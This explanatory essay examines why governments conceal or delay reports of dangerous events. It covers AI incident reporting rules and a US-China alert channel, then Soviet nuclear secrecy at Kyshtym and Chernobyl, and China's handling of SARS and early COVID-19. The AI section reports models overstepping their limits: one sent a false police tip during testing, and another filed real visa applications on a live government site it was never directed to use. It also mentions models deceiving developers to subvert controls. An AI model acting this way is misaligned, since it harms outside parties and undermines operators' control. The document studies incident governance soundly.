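# Why governments conceal or delay reports of dangerous AI events, and what would change that

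## What counts as concealing a dangerous event?

Governments have often learned of a nuclear accident, an epidemic or a weapons accident before the people in danger did, and some have kept the news from their citizens, other states, or both. The same problem now arises with artificial intelligence (AI). Companies run AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own and sometimes do things nobody ordered. Lawmakers have begun to require reports of serious failures.

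The decision is much the same in each field. A government learns of a dangerous event before others do. If it tells them, they can protect themselves and may send help, but they may also impose sanctions. Here, "sanctions" means any burden that others impose after a report, such as trade bans, travel bans, export controls or new regulation. If the government stays silent, it avoids sanctions for as long as others don't know about the event. If they find out, they may also punish it for staying silent.

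Let H stand for the value of the help a government gets by reporting, C for the damage from sanctions after a report, p for the probability that outsiders discover a hidden event, and F for the damage to the government if they do. A government that weighs only its own interests does better by reporting when H + pF > C. Suppose that discovery does twice as much damage as a report and that nobody offers help. The government then does better by staying silent as long as the chance of discovery is below one half. If help makes up for half the damage from reporting, that threshold falls to one quarter.

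This leaves out a lot, including harm to foreigners and the chance that an untreated problem will grow. It also treats a government as a single person who knows what happened, which is often wrong.

### Silence, delay and not knowing

Concealment means knowingly withholding or falsifying information that others need about a dangerous event. Many failures to report fully and promptly do not fit this definition. Some officials tell part of the truth, some tell all of it late, and some never find out what happened.

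| Conduct | What those responsible know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outright concealment | They know, and they withhold or falsify the news | The Soviet Union did not acknowledge the 1957 explosion of a waste tank at its Mayak plutonium plant until 1989 |
| Minimizing | They know, and they admit only part | The operator of the Fukushima nuclear plant spoke of "core damage" for two months in 2011, although reactor fuel had melted |
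| Delay | They know, and they tell others late | Soviet officials announced the Chernobyl explosion of April 26, 1986 on the evening of April 28 |
| Strategic ignorance | They choose not to look | The US Department of Agriculture refused in 2004 to let a beef company test all its cattle for mad cow disease |
| Lack of capacity | They cannot find out | Ebola spread in Guinea from December 2013, and laboratories identified it only in March 2014 |

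Some delay is honest, because officials have to confirm a measurement or a diagnosis, and a false alarm also does damage. Delay becomes concealment when officials know enough for people at risk to act on but still withhold it. In a particular case, the main dispute is often about where that point lies.

Strategic ignorance means choosing not to look for information that would create a duty to report or act. It is not strictly concealment, because people cannot withhold information they do not have. But the people at risk are no better off, and the ignorance is still deliberate. The motive is hard to prove. In the cattle case, the company wanted to test young animals to reassure buyers in Japan. The department argued that these tests had no value for food safety, while critics thought the government preferred not to find another infected cow.

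A state that chooses not to monitor for dangerous AI events looks the same from abroad as one that lacks the ability to, because neither reports anything. Poor monitoring can therefore give a government an easy source of plausible deniability, which is the ability to deny knowledge or responsibility because the evidence is unclear.

### The reporting chain

News of a dangerous event usually reaches foreign states in steps that together form the reporting chain. The operator of a plant, hospital or computer system notices something and tells local officials, who tell the national government, which then decides whether to warn other states or an international body. A notification is a direct warning from a state or company to another state or an international body.

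People at each link in the reporting chain have their own reasons not to pass a report on. An operator fears blame and lawsuits. Hoefer, in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026), notes that a candid report may record what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, all of which would be useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor. Local officials answer to superiors who may punish bad news. National leaders worry about sanctions and prestige. Even a willing sender needs the recipient to answer. Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, recall that US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

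If news of a dangerous event must pass through three handovers, and each succeeds nine times out of ten, it reaches foreign states only about 73 percent of the time (assuming the failures are independent). A national government can therefore be silent in good faith while provincial officials know all about the event. A treaty promise by a national government directly binds only the final handover, and affects the earlier ones only if the government changes the incentives of the people below it.

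With AI, the operator is usually a private company that understands its own system far better than any official does, and there may be no local authority between the company and the national government. The first outsider to notice an incident may be someone the system affected. US federal guidance of October 2026 accordingly advises developers to set up channels for third parties to report incidents to them.

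### Three clocks

Measuring a delay requires knowing when the event happened, when someone detected it, and when they told others. Hoefer distinguishes similar "clocks" using a case at Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models. During testing in July 2026, one of its models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and contacted the police in early October.

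The three dates give two intervals. The time from event to detection depends on how good the monitoring is and how hard anyone wanted to look. The time from detection to telling is the actual reporting delay, when someone knew and others did not. The police criticized a lag of roughly two months in detecting and reporting the tip, which combines both intervals, but most of that time passed before Anthropic knew. The Guinea outbreak similarly spread undetected for months and was then announced quickly. At Mayak, the operators knew of the explosion at once, but more than three decades of silence followed.

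The date of detection is usually the hardest to verify. Outsiders can often establish when an event happened and when it was announced, but the date of detection usually comes from the organization whose conduct is in question. An organization that wants to look prompt has a motive to give a later date than the true one.

The third clock also needs a named recipient, because the time taken to report an event depends on who is being told. A company might warn the affected party on one day, its government a week later and the public after a month. A government might inform its allies long before its own citizens.

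### What the law requires

Two treaties require states to notify others, and both leave room for judgment about when that duty begins. States adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident in September 1986, five months after Chernobyl. It applies when an accident releases or is likely to release radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border in amounts that could matter for another state's safety. The state where the accident happened must then "forthwith" notify the states that are or may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and give the time, place and nature of the accident. The convention sets no limit in hours. States may report accidents with nuclear weapons but are not required to.

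Member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) revised the International Health Regulations in 2005, after the SARS epidemic. The regulations require a state to notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing that an event may be a public health emergency of international concern. Officials ask whether the event's impact is serious, whether the event is unusual or unexpected, whether it may spread internationally, and whether it may lead to restrictions on travel or trade. The state must notify the WHO if at least two of the answers are yes, or if there is even one case of certain listed diseases, including smallpox and SARS.

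The 24-hour deadline starts when the state completes its assessment, not when the outbreak begins or a test first looks suspicious. The regulations separately call on national authorities to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, so a state that follows both rules should notify within three days of those authorities receiving the report. A state can postpone the deadline by delaying its assessment, and neither treaty sets a penalty for failing to notify.

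AI has no general equivalent of the health rules. Existing duties require companies to report to the authorities of a particular jurisdiction, but do not require states to warn one another. Most also apply later in the course of events than the health rules do. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that most reporting duties under the European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a law on the most advanced models, apply only after harm has occurred. Under the California law, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) must be reported only if it results in death, injury or property damage. The main exception covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls.

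Gomez and colleagues instead propose a short list of events, modeled on the health regulations, that would each trigger escalation even if no one had yet confirmed harm. The list covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over a system. They argue that a developer may see the dangerous act but not the damage, which happens on someone else's systems.

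In the United States, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on advanced AI, announced in October 2026 that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models. According to Hoefer, Emil Michael, who heads research and engineering at the Department of War, then became responsible for working out how companies should report. The administration calls AI in general "super intelligence," or SI.

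### What a dangerous AI event is

A dangerous AI event is one in which an AI system causes or nearly causes serious harm, or acts outside its operator's control. The most exact official wording for the part about control comes from *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The document sets out ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions with software tools.

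The agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits their operator set, whether those limits define the task or protect human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it. If an agent obeys commands that an outsider hid in a web page, the agencies count the action as instructed. A control incident can happen during development, testing or ordinary use, and it need not affect anyone outside the company.

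A near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. Companies are tempted to leave near misses out of their records because nothing happened that an outsider could discover.

The agencies also separate control incidents from cybersecurity incidents. A cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information, while a control incident originates with an AI system. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's network without orders. But an agent that makes a payment or moves machinery without authorization has caused a control incident without any hacking.

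A control incident can be undramatic, as another of Anthropic's disclosures shows. A model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. When the practice version failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted it there. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August 2026, none of which the department processed. Nobody had attacked the model or told it to use the live site. Hoefer considers this very close to what the agencies describe.

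Dangerous AI events include more than control incidents. A bulletin on NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also includes attacks on AI systems and harms from misuse or malfunction. If a spy agency uses a model to break into foreign networks, that is a dangerous AI event but not a control incident, because the model followed its user's instructions. The word "significant" is also open to interpretation. The agencies advise each organization to set its own criteria and severity scores, and they list a common severity scale as future work, which leaves room for disputes over reporting thresholds.

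### The US-China incident channel

The closest thing to an international arrangement for AI notification is an agreement the United States and China announced in September 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng in New York on September 20 and told reporters that Washington had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security. Bessent did not explain how it would work. Chinese President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington within days, and both governments then published lists of outcomes.

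Each government described the channel in one sentence. In the Chinese version, which appears in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the two countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents." The White House version has "SI incidents" instead of "AI incidents." Both governments also announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as promising it "in November 2026."

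The sentences leave nearly everything undefined. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that it was not clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. Neither sentence includes Bessent's earlier limit (a threat to national security), sets a deadline, or mentions near misses. The two governments also agreed only to a communication channel, which lets a state send a warning if it wishes, whereas the nuclear convention obliges a state to send one.

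Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the mechanism would need designated contacts, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures. He thought it did not depend on prior trust because it rests on vulnerabilities that both countries share. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thought the channel was well within reach, but he questioned whether the two sides would use it effectively and pointed out that it did not include the private sector. That omission matters a great deal because companies would detect most AI incidents, while the channel connects two governments that are the last to receive reports.

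Before the November talks, Bessent said the channel should let either side promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). As of November 17, public statements still did not name who would staff the channel or describe what would follow an alert.

President Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen two days later. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026) and discussed superintelligence without agreeing on a definition. Bessent said afterward that they had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That principle concerns the use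 of weapons and does not oblige either government to report an accident. It is unclear whether the officials in Shenzhen decided what would trigger an alert, who would receive it, or how soon.

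## Why did the Soviet Union hide Kyshtym and Chernobyl?

The Soviet government took almost 32 years to acknowledge the 1957 explosion at its Mayak plutonium plant. It acknowledged the Chernobyl explosion in less than three days, but kept hiding the scale of the accident and part of its cause. Historians have notes of what Soviet leaders said to each other in private about Chernobyl, and such records are rare.

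### Kyshtym

Mayak, in the southern Urals, made plutonium for nuclear weapons and kept its liquid waste in water-cooled metal tanks. In September 1957 the temperature control on one tank failed. The water evaporated, the remaining nitrate salts heated to about 350°C, and the tank exploded on September 29. The explosion released about 20 million curies of radioactivity (740 petabecquerels). Nine-tenths of it fell within five kilometers. Wind carried the other 2 million curies northeast over an area with 217 settlements and about 270,000 people, though most of that area was only lightly contaminated.

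Plant specialists measured radiation along the cloud's path that night, and officials approved an emergency program on October 2. They moved the 1,100 people of the three nearest villages within two weeks. But 2,280 people in seven other settlements waited about 250 days to be moved, and 8,300 more waited between 11 and 22 months.

Officials told these people very little. Thomas Rabl wrote for the Environment & Society Portal in 2012 that regional newspapers speculated the strange colors in the sky were polar lights, and that nobody explained the orders to slaughter livestock and bury crops. Brown's *The Kyshtym Explosion* describes soldiers in protective suits giving the instructions while farmers and their children did the work with bare hands. Other accounts, written long afterward, describe deliberate concealment. According to Bellona (2017), an environmental group, people who mopped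 up the fallout were falsely told that a coal boiler had exploded in Kyshtym, a few kilometers away. Window on Eurasia (2025), a blog on Russian affairs, reports that clean-up workers had to sign 25-year non-disclosure agreements, and that officials sent workers to other plants before doctors could diagnose them. People kept using pastures and hayfields inside the closed zone, partly because they had no official information about the contamination.

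The authorities said more to people whose labor they needed. Mayak's workers lived in Chelyabinsk-40, a closed city with good shops and high wages. About 3,000 of them quit in the months after the explosion. Brown writes that managers spent 11 million rubles to persuade residents that the city was safe. The departures stopped, and some of those who had left asked to come back.

Chelyabinsk-40 did not receive foreign visitors and was on no Soviet map until 1989, as the Federation of American Scientists notes. Its residents swore oaths of secrecy before they started work. The accident is named after Kyshtym, the nearest place on published maps. Silence was therefore the default, and announcing the accident would have required a decision to reveal where it happened and what the plant was for. Discovery also had few consequences for a long time, because the CIA knew of the accident by 1960 and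 kept quiet about it.

The Soviet Union admitted the Kyshtym accident in June 1989, in a brief item by Tass, the state news agency, about a local debate over a new nuclear power station, according to Deseret News' *USSR admits 57 N blast at weapons plant*. Tass said the accident had stayed secret because it happened at a military plant, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Acknowledge 1957 Accident* reports. In the same item, Tass reported no casualties and said that more than 10,000 people had been "urgently evacuated," although most of them had waited eight months or longer. Military secrecy explains less than Tass suggested, because officials could have warned farmers about their milk and hay without mentioning plutonium.

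### Chernobyl: the first three days

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded at about 1:24 a.m. on April 26, 1986, during an electrical test. The first news to reach Moscow was false. Viktor Bryukhanov, the plant's director, told the Communist Party secretary for energy, Vladimir Dolgikh, that the fire was out and the reactor undamaged. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, got its first official report from the Ministry of Energy, which wrote that the fire had ended at 3:30 a.m. and the core was being cooled. The ministry also passed on the health ministry's view that evacuating the nearby town was "unnecessary." Both accounts appear in *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019), a collection from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

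Later that morning Bryukhanov signed an accident report that, according to Higginbotham in *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4*, greatly understated radiation around the station. The KGB, the Soviet security service, made a similar error, reporting that day that the level at the site was up to 1,000 microroentgens an hour. Geist (2014), in *Political Fallout*, a study based on Ukrainian archives, points out that this was the highest value the plant's working meters could show. The true level was about 10,000 times higher. Parts of Pripyat, the town built for the plant's workers, also had hundreds of times more radiation than the KGB reported there.

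At 8 p.m. the Ukrainian government secretly ordered preparations to evacuate Pripyat, using 1,125 buses. The evacuation began the next afternoon, about 36 hours after the explosion. Many accounts say that Boris Shcherbina, the deputy prime minister in charge at the scene, decided on the evacuation on Saturday evening. Geist thinks these accounts are mistaken and reflect the confusion of the time, and notes that civil defense officers protested against the delay. The journalist Vladimir Gubarev later wrote to the party leadership that the radiation situation in Pripyat had been clear within an hour, but that local officials could do nothing without orders from Moscow.

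The Politburo discussed the accident on Monday, April 28, and Tass published the first short announcement that evening. Radiation monitors at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden had raised the alarm earlier that day.

### What the leaders said on April 28

Documents show that the Politburo first discussed Chernobyl on April 28. The National Security Archive published a nearly verbatim record of that meeting in English as *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (National Security Archive, 1986). Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist who became a Soviet legislator and copied secret Chernobyl papers in 1991, dated the first discussion to April 29 in her article *Chernobyl's Dirty Secrets* (Yaroshinskaya, 2011). As she wrote in a later essay, April 29 was when a smaller group that the Politburo set up to manage the response first met.

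By then the leaders knew a great deal. Dolgikh reported 1,000 roentgens near the reactor and 130 people with radiation poisoning, and Prime Minister Nikolai Ryzhkov said the cloud had reached Vilnius, Lithuania, the day before. Viktor Chebrikov, the head of the KGB, said the population was calm but only a small circle knew about the accident.

Mikhail Gorbachev, the party leader, asked what to do with the information, then called for a quick statement. Yegor Ligachev, Alexander Yakovlev, Heydar Aliyev and Chebrikov agreed. Anatoly Dobrynin, who had been ambassador in Washington for more than two decades, said the Americans would notice the explosion and the cloud anyway. In terms of the previous section's inequality, his point was that the probability of discovery was close to one, so the Soviet leaders would gain very little from silence.

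Nobody in the published record argued for silence. The reservations came from Andrei Gromyko, the former foreign minister, who wanted wording that would not cause "excessive anxiety or panic." He also suggested giving special information to allied states ("our friends") because they bought Soviet equipment for nuclear power stations. Gorbachev replied that the Soviet public should be informed first.

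These men knew that someone was taking notes, and agreeing to make a quick statement did not commit them to revealing much. It is also unclear how far Sweden forced them to speak. The record does not give the hour of the meeting, and nobody in it mentions the Swedish alarm. But in July Gorbachev asked why the leadership had first heard of the radioactive cloud from the Swedes.

### From the announcement to the television address

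For the next two weeks, officials secretly collected detailed information and released little of it. The hospital figures below come from documents that Higginbotham and Yaroshinskaya found, and Geist describes the parade and the circular.

| Date | What officials recorded in secret | What happened in public |
|---|---|---|
| April 30 | 468 people are in hospital in Ukraine, 79 of them children | Police informants overhear talk of up to 600 deaths |
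| May 1 | Radiation in Kyiv has been rising sharply since the day before | The May Day parade in Kyiv goes ahead |
| May 6 | 3,454 people are in hospital, 367 of them with radiation sickness | Officials hold a brief news conference in Moscow |
| May 8 | The health ministry raises the permitted public exposure tenfold, and up to fiftyfold in special cases | Party propagandists receive instructions to say that the population is fully informed |
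| May 12–14 | 10,198 people are in hospital, 345 of them with symptoms of radiation sickness | Gorbachev speaks about the accident on television on May 14 |

The propagandists were told to destroy the May 8 circular after reading it. Valentina Shevchenko, who headed the presidium of Ukraine's legislature in 1986, said in 2011 that Moscow had insisted on the parade. Her account is plausible, but she gave it 25 years later, and it shifts blame away from her own government.

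The hospital count soon fell. Yaroshinskaya infers from the sequence of events that the new exposure limits explain the sudden discharges. The evidence of deliberate disguise is firmer. On May 21 the deputy health minister in Moscow sent a coded telegram about patients who had been exposed to radiation but did not have acute radiation sickness. According to Higginbotham, it instructed Ukrainian doctors to record "vascular dystonia," a nervous complaint, and not mention radiation.

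On July 8 the KGB issued a list of 26 kinds of restricted information about the accident (*Inventory of Information Subject to Classification on Issues related to the Accident*, 1986, Wilson Center Digital Archive). The first was anything that revealed the accident's "true causes". Others included contaminated food, rates of sickness among people exposed, treatment results and the number of workers in high-radiation areas. Some items were fully classified and others were for official use only. In September 1987 Shcherbina approved another decree that kept almost all data on environmental damage from the public, including where radiation exceeded the permitted maximum.

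### What the Soviet experts left out in Vienna

The government was more forthcoming abroad. In May it agreed to supply daily radiation readings from seven measuring stations and to take part in an international review. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) held the review in Vienna on August 25–29. Soviet experts brought a long technical report, *The Accident at the Chernobyl' Nuclear Power Plant and Its Consequences* (USSR State Committee on the Utilization of Atomic Energy, 1986), based on the conclusions of the government's investigation.

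In their account, they put most of the blame on the operators. They admitted one serious design weakness, that power could rise when cooling water turned to steam, but did not mention a fault in the control rods, which operators lower into a reactor to shut it down. In an RBMK, the type of reactor at Chernobyl, a section of graphite hung below the neutron-absorbing part of each rod. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the lower part of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so an emergency shutdown could briefly increase the power there.

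Gorbachev and his colleagues had heard about this seven weeks earlier. On July 3, according to the National Security Archive's *CC CPSU Politburo Session* (1986), Shcherbina told them that the rods could make the reactor less stable as they began to enter the core. He called RBMK reactors "potentially dangerous" and proposed building no more beyond those already under construction. The experts in Vienna did supply data on the rods' position, from which Western analysts worked out the effect. Soviet experts first acknowledged the effect in 1987.

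The IAEA's safety advisers based their 1986 report on the Vienna presentations and revised it in 1992. The revision, *INSAG-7*, says the original would have been different if the advisers had known about the rods. They also withdrew the charge that the operators had broken safety procedures by running the reactor for long below 700 megawatts of thermal power. Soviet experts had told them that the procedures forbade this, but no such rule existed before the accident. In July 1986, Shcherbina had described a shutdown rule at that level as something "now" in force, so the experts may have presented the new rule as an old one.

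### The accidents that operators did not hear about

Secrecy had also done damage before 1986. The blog post *The Soviet Union's pre-Chernobyl nuclear safety record* counts at least thirteen serious accidents at Soviet power reactors before Chernobyl, none of them known to the public. Three events at plants with RBMK reactors, the type used at Chernobyl, were direct warnings.

In 1975 an accident that some specialists regard as a precursor of Chernobyl damaged the core of unit 1 at the Leningrad plant. In September 1982 fuel failed in unit 1 at Chernobyl. Shcherbina told the Politburo that the ministry's investigation had been poor and had not established the cause, although the chief engineer lost his job. In 1983 staff at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania discovered the control rod effect.

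*INSAG-7* concludes that the staff at Chernobyl did not know the nature and causes of the 1975 Leningrad accident, because the organizations that ran the plants did not exchange information. In July 1986, Bryukhanov told the Politburo that the 1982 accident was essentially the same situation as the one in April, and that his plant had not known about the similar one at Leningrad.

As a result, the operators did not understand why the rules required them to keep the equivalent of at least 15 rods in the core. They thought the limit was for spreading the power evenly, and did not realize that with fewer rods the reactor became much less stable. Bryukhanov admitted that he had not known the reason for the limit either, and said that his staff had been confident in the emergency shutdown button. On the night of the accident the operators had raised almost all the rods, and the reactor exploded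 within seconds of the command to shut it down. *INSAG-7* does not establish what started the surge of power, but it describes the insertion of the rods as probably decisive in making the surge so destructive.

Secrecy explains only part of this. The Leningrad lesson did not reach Chernobyl's operators, but after the discovery at Ignalina, the chief designer told the other RBMK plants and promised to correct the rods. He never made the changes, and the plants did not adopt the precautions he recommended, apparently because people thought the dangerous conditions would never arise. The government had no overview either. When a Politburo member asked whether anyone had analyzed and summarized past accidents, Shcherbina answered that ministries had discussed each one but nobody had examined them as a whole. There had been 1,042 emergency shutdowns of power units in five years, 104 of them at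 Chernobyl.

### Weighing the motives

Historians and participants have offered four main explanations for Soviet secrecy about these accidents, and each fits some periods better than others.

Officials played down bad news as they reported it, which explains much of the delay in the first day and a half after the Chernobyl accident. Bryukhanov, the plant's director, had reason to do so because he was paid double for meeting the electricity quota and could expect punishment for a disaster. Some of the underreporting was unintentional, because the meters could not register radiation levels that high. Accurate data also failed to reach some officials. Yuri Izrael, whose agency monitored radiation, told the Politburo that he had sent data to the Ukrainian government at 11:20 on Saturday morning. Nikolai Slyunkov, the party leader in neighboring Belarus, replied that his republic never received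 it. None of this excuses the leaders' conduct after April 28, because by then they had the main facts.

Military secrecy is the best explanation for Kyshtym. It applies less directly to Chernobyl, a civilian power station whose existence was no secret. But Chernobyl's reactor type, the RBMK, descended from reactors that made plutonium for weapons, and the Ministry of Medium Machine Building, which ran the weapons program, oversaw its design. Gorbachev complained in July that this ministry had escaped scientific, state and party control. Its habits of secrecy help to explain why Chernobyl's staff learned so little about the reactor they were running, but not why doctors had to falsify diagnoses.

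Exports and prestige gave Soviet leaders reasons both to disclose and to conceal. In April, Gromyko mentioned foreign customers as a reason to tell allies more, although the power reactors those allies had bought were of a different type from Chernobyl's. By July, Shcherbina was passing on a warning from experts that an international inspection would lead to the RBMK being "ostracized," and he spoke of regaining the nuclear industry's good name. Blaming the operators was convenient because it condemned a few individuals and left the other RBMK reactors running. It also suited the Western nuclear industry, whose spokesmen, according to Nuclear Engineering International, endorsed the Soviet emphasis on human error while reassuring their own publics. The case that exports and prestige motivated the concealment rests on Shcherbina's statements and the timing, as nobody has produced an order to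 hide the control rods' design flaw for the sake of sales.

Fear for the government's legitimacy best explains what happened after April 28. Geist found that the civil defense organization pushed to warn and evacuate people promptly, while the Communist Party and the KGB worried more about the threat to their legitimacy than about public health. This is strong evidence because officials in the same crisis wanted different things, so confusion alone cannot explain the delay. The KGB also told its informants among foreign students in Kyiv to find out who was spreading alarming rumors.

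The Soviet government was more open with foreigners than with its own citizens about some aspects of Chernobyl, which supports Geist's view. Its experts discussed the release of radioactive material with an international audience in Vienna, weeks after the KGB had restricted the same subject at home. If the government had mainly feared foreign penalties, it should have been most secretive toward foreigners. According to *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020), the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov complained to Gorbachev in November 1988 that people abroad knew more about Chernobyl than Soviet citizens did. The main exception is the fault in the control rods, which the experts withheld from foreigners too.

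Secrecy did not protect the government's credibility. The CIA later reported, in *The Chernobyl' Accident*, that official assurances about cancer had not calmed Soviet citizens' fears and that people were reluctant to believe promises of safer reactors. Foreigners disbelieved even accurate statements. An American news agency reported that the death toll might exceed 2,000, and a US government memo called the official figure of two deaths "preposterous," although two people had died on the first day.

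## Why did China hide SARS, and what did it hold back about COVID-19?

China hid the scale of severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS), a pneumonia caused by a new coronavirus, for much of the winter and spring of 2002–03. It announced the COVID-19 outbreak far sooner, within days of doctors raising the alarm in December 2019. But over the next three weeks officials held back the virus's genome and played down signs that it spread between people.

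### How SARS stayed hidden

The first known SARS patient fell ill in mid-November 2002 in Foshan, in the southern province of Guangdong. Yanzhong Huang, a specialist in Chinese health politics, describes the official response in a chapter of the Institute of Medicine's *Learning from SARS* (2004). Health workers noticed a "strange disease" by mid-December. A team from the province and the national health ministry finished a report on it on January 27, 2003. The report was marked "top secret," and for three days no provincial health official authorized to open it was available. The province then sent hospitals a bulletin, but most health workers were on vacation for the Chinese New Year. The classification also kept Guangdong from warning other provinces and neighboring Hong Kong.

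The public learned of the disease on February 8, when text messages about a "deadly flu" spread through Guangzhou, the provincial capital. Residents soon emptied the pharmacies of antibiotics. Provincial officials held press conferences on February 11 and admitted to 305 cases. The health ministry reported 300 cases and five deaths to the WHO the same day, according to *Internet and Free Press Are Associated with Reduced Lags in Global Outbreak* (McAlarnen, Smith and colleagues, 2014). Huang thinks the ministry first informed the WHO around February 7. Either way, nearly three months had passed since the first case, although doctors took roughly a month to recognize that the disease was new.

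This openness lasted less than two weeks. Guangzhou's government declared the illness under control on February 11, and on February 23 the provincial propaganda bureau stopped the press from reporting on it. In late February an infected doctor traveled from Guangzhou to Hong Kong and passed the virus to residents and international travelers.

By March the disease was in Beijing, where the National People's Congress, China's legislature, was about to hold its annual session. Jiang Yanyong, a retired surgeon at a military hospital, later said that staff in the city's military hospitals were briefed on SARS early that month and ordered not to publicize what they learned in case it disturbed the session. According to Huang, the city government hid the extent of the epidemic from the party leadership as well as the public. WHO experts who came to China in late March waited eight days for permission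 to visit Guangdong. They could not inspect Beijing's military hospitals until April 9.

Relying on a health ministry briefing, the State Council, China's cabinet, declared on April 2 that SARS was under effective control. The health minister, Zhang Wenkang, said the same at a news conference. Jiang then wrote to two television stations and accused Zhang of lying. Neither station followed up, but *Time* magazine published the story on its website. On April 17 the Politburo Standing Committee, the party's innermost leadership, warned officials against covering up cases. Three days later the leadership dismissed Zhang and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong, and officials raised the city's count of confirmed cases from 37 to 339. The count jumped because it now included patients whom earlier counts had left out.

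### Why silence was the easy choice

Under China's state secrets rules, any outbreak of infectious disease was secret until the health ministry, or a body it authorized, announced it. A doctor or journalist who spoke first risked prosecution. The law on infectious diseases also required provinces to get the ministry's permission before publicizing an epidemic. Because atypical pneumonia was not on the list of diseases under surveillance, local officials had no legal duty to report it.

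Officials also had personal reasons to keep quiet, because their superiors judged them on economic growth and social stability, and a mishap could keep them from being promoted. Huang argues that officials at every level therefore distorted what they passed upward. He notes that officials elsewhere do this too, but that citizens' groups in democracies can check on them, whereas Chinese leaders depended on the officials themselves for information.

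The outbreak made matters worse by coinciding with a change of leadership. The party had chosen new top leaders in November 2002, and the legislature was to install a new government at its March session. Jiang ties the silence in Beijing's hospitals directly to that session. The evidence about national leaders is weaker, because Huang infers from their inaction that they were "likely" too busy with the succession to give instructions before April 2.

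Until mid-April, the health ministry could not have produced an accurate SARS total for Beijing, because the army controlled 16 of the city's 175 hospitals and withheld their figures. The ministry was also weak because its minister had no seat in the Politburo and provincial governments controlled the staff and money of their own health bureaus.

Some of the damage came from ignorance. The secret January report did not mention that the disease seemed highly contagious, so publishing it would not have given doctors the warning they most needed. In February the chief virologist of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention (the Chinese CDC) wrongly blamed chlamydia, a bacterium, after examining two samples. Canada, which had no such secrecy, also struggled to control SARS.

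McAlarnen and colleagues report that SARS infected more than 8,000 people in 29 countries and cost the world economy an estimated $30 billion to $100 billion. Nobody has established how much of that loss the concealment caused. The National Research Council's *Incentives for Disease Surveillance, Reporting, and Response* (2009) warned that the same delay could have been catastrophic if the virus had been more transmissible.

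### The first warnings in Wuhan

By December 27, 2019, doctors in several Wuhan hospitals had reported cases of unexplained pneumonia to local disease control centers. Vision Medicals, a commercial laboratory, had pieced together most of the genome of a new coronavirus resembling SARS. It shared the data with Wuhan officials, according to the Associated Press' *China significantly delayed releasing coronavirus info* (2020). On December 29, another hospital reported seven cases to the city and the province. Three of these patients were from one family with no known link to the Huanan Seafood Market, where investigators suspected the outbreak had started.

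On December 30, Wuhan's health commission ordered hospitals to report their cases and keep them secret. The order leaked within hours. An ophthalmologist, Li Wenliang, warned fellow doctors in a private group that day, and his message also spread widely. On January 1, the police announced that they had punished eight "rumormongers," and national television broadcast the news the next day. The police reprimanded Li on January 3, and he died of COVID-19 five weeks later. The punishments intimidated the whole profession, according to Dali Yang of the University of Chicago, whose book is the basis for Oxford University Press's *A chronology of the COVID-19 outbreak in Wuhan, China* (2024).

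Wuhan announced 27 cases on December 31, with national approval but without mentioning a coronavirus. *COVID-19* (2021), a review by the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response for the WHO's member states, found that the WHO learned of the outbreak that day by three routes, none of them a notification from Beijing. Taiwan's disease control agency wrote to the WHO after seeing media reports, an informal alert service picked up the same news, and WHO staff in China saw the city's bulletin. The WHO asked for information on January 1, and China supplied details of 44 cases on January 3.

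### The genome

On January 1, an official of the National Health Commission, the successor to the health ministry, told the Wuhan Institute of Virology not to release any results. By the next day, the institute had sequenced almost the whole genome of the virus. On January 3, the commission sent laboratories a confidential notice ordering them to destroy their samples of the virus or hand them to designated institutes, and to publish nothing about it without permission. The Chinese magazine *Caixin* first revealed the notice, which the Associated Press also saw.

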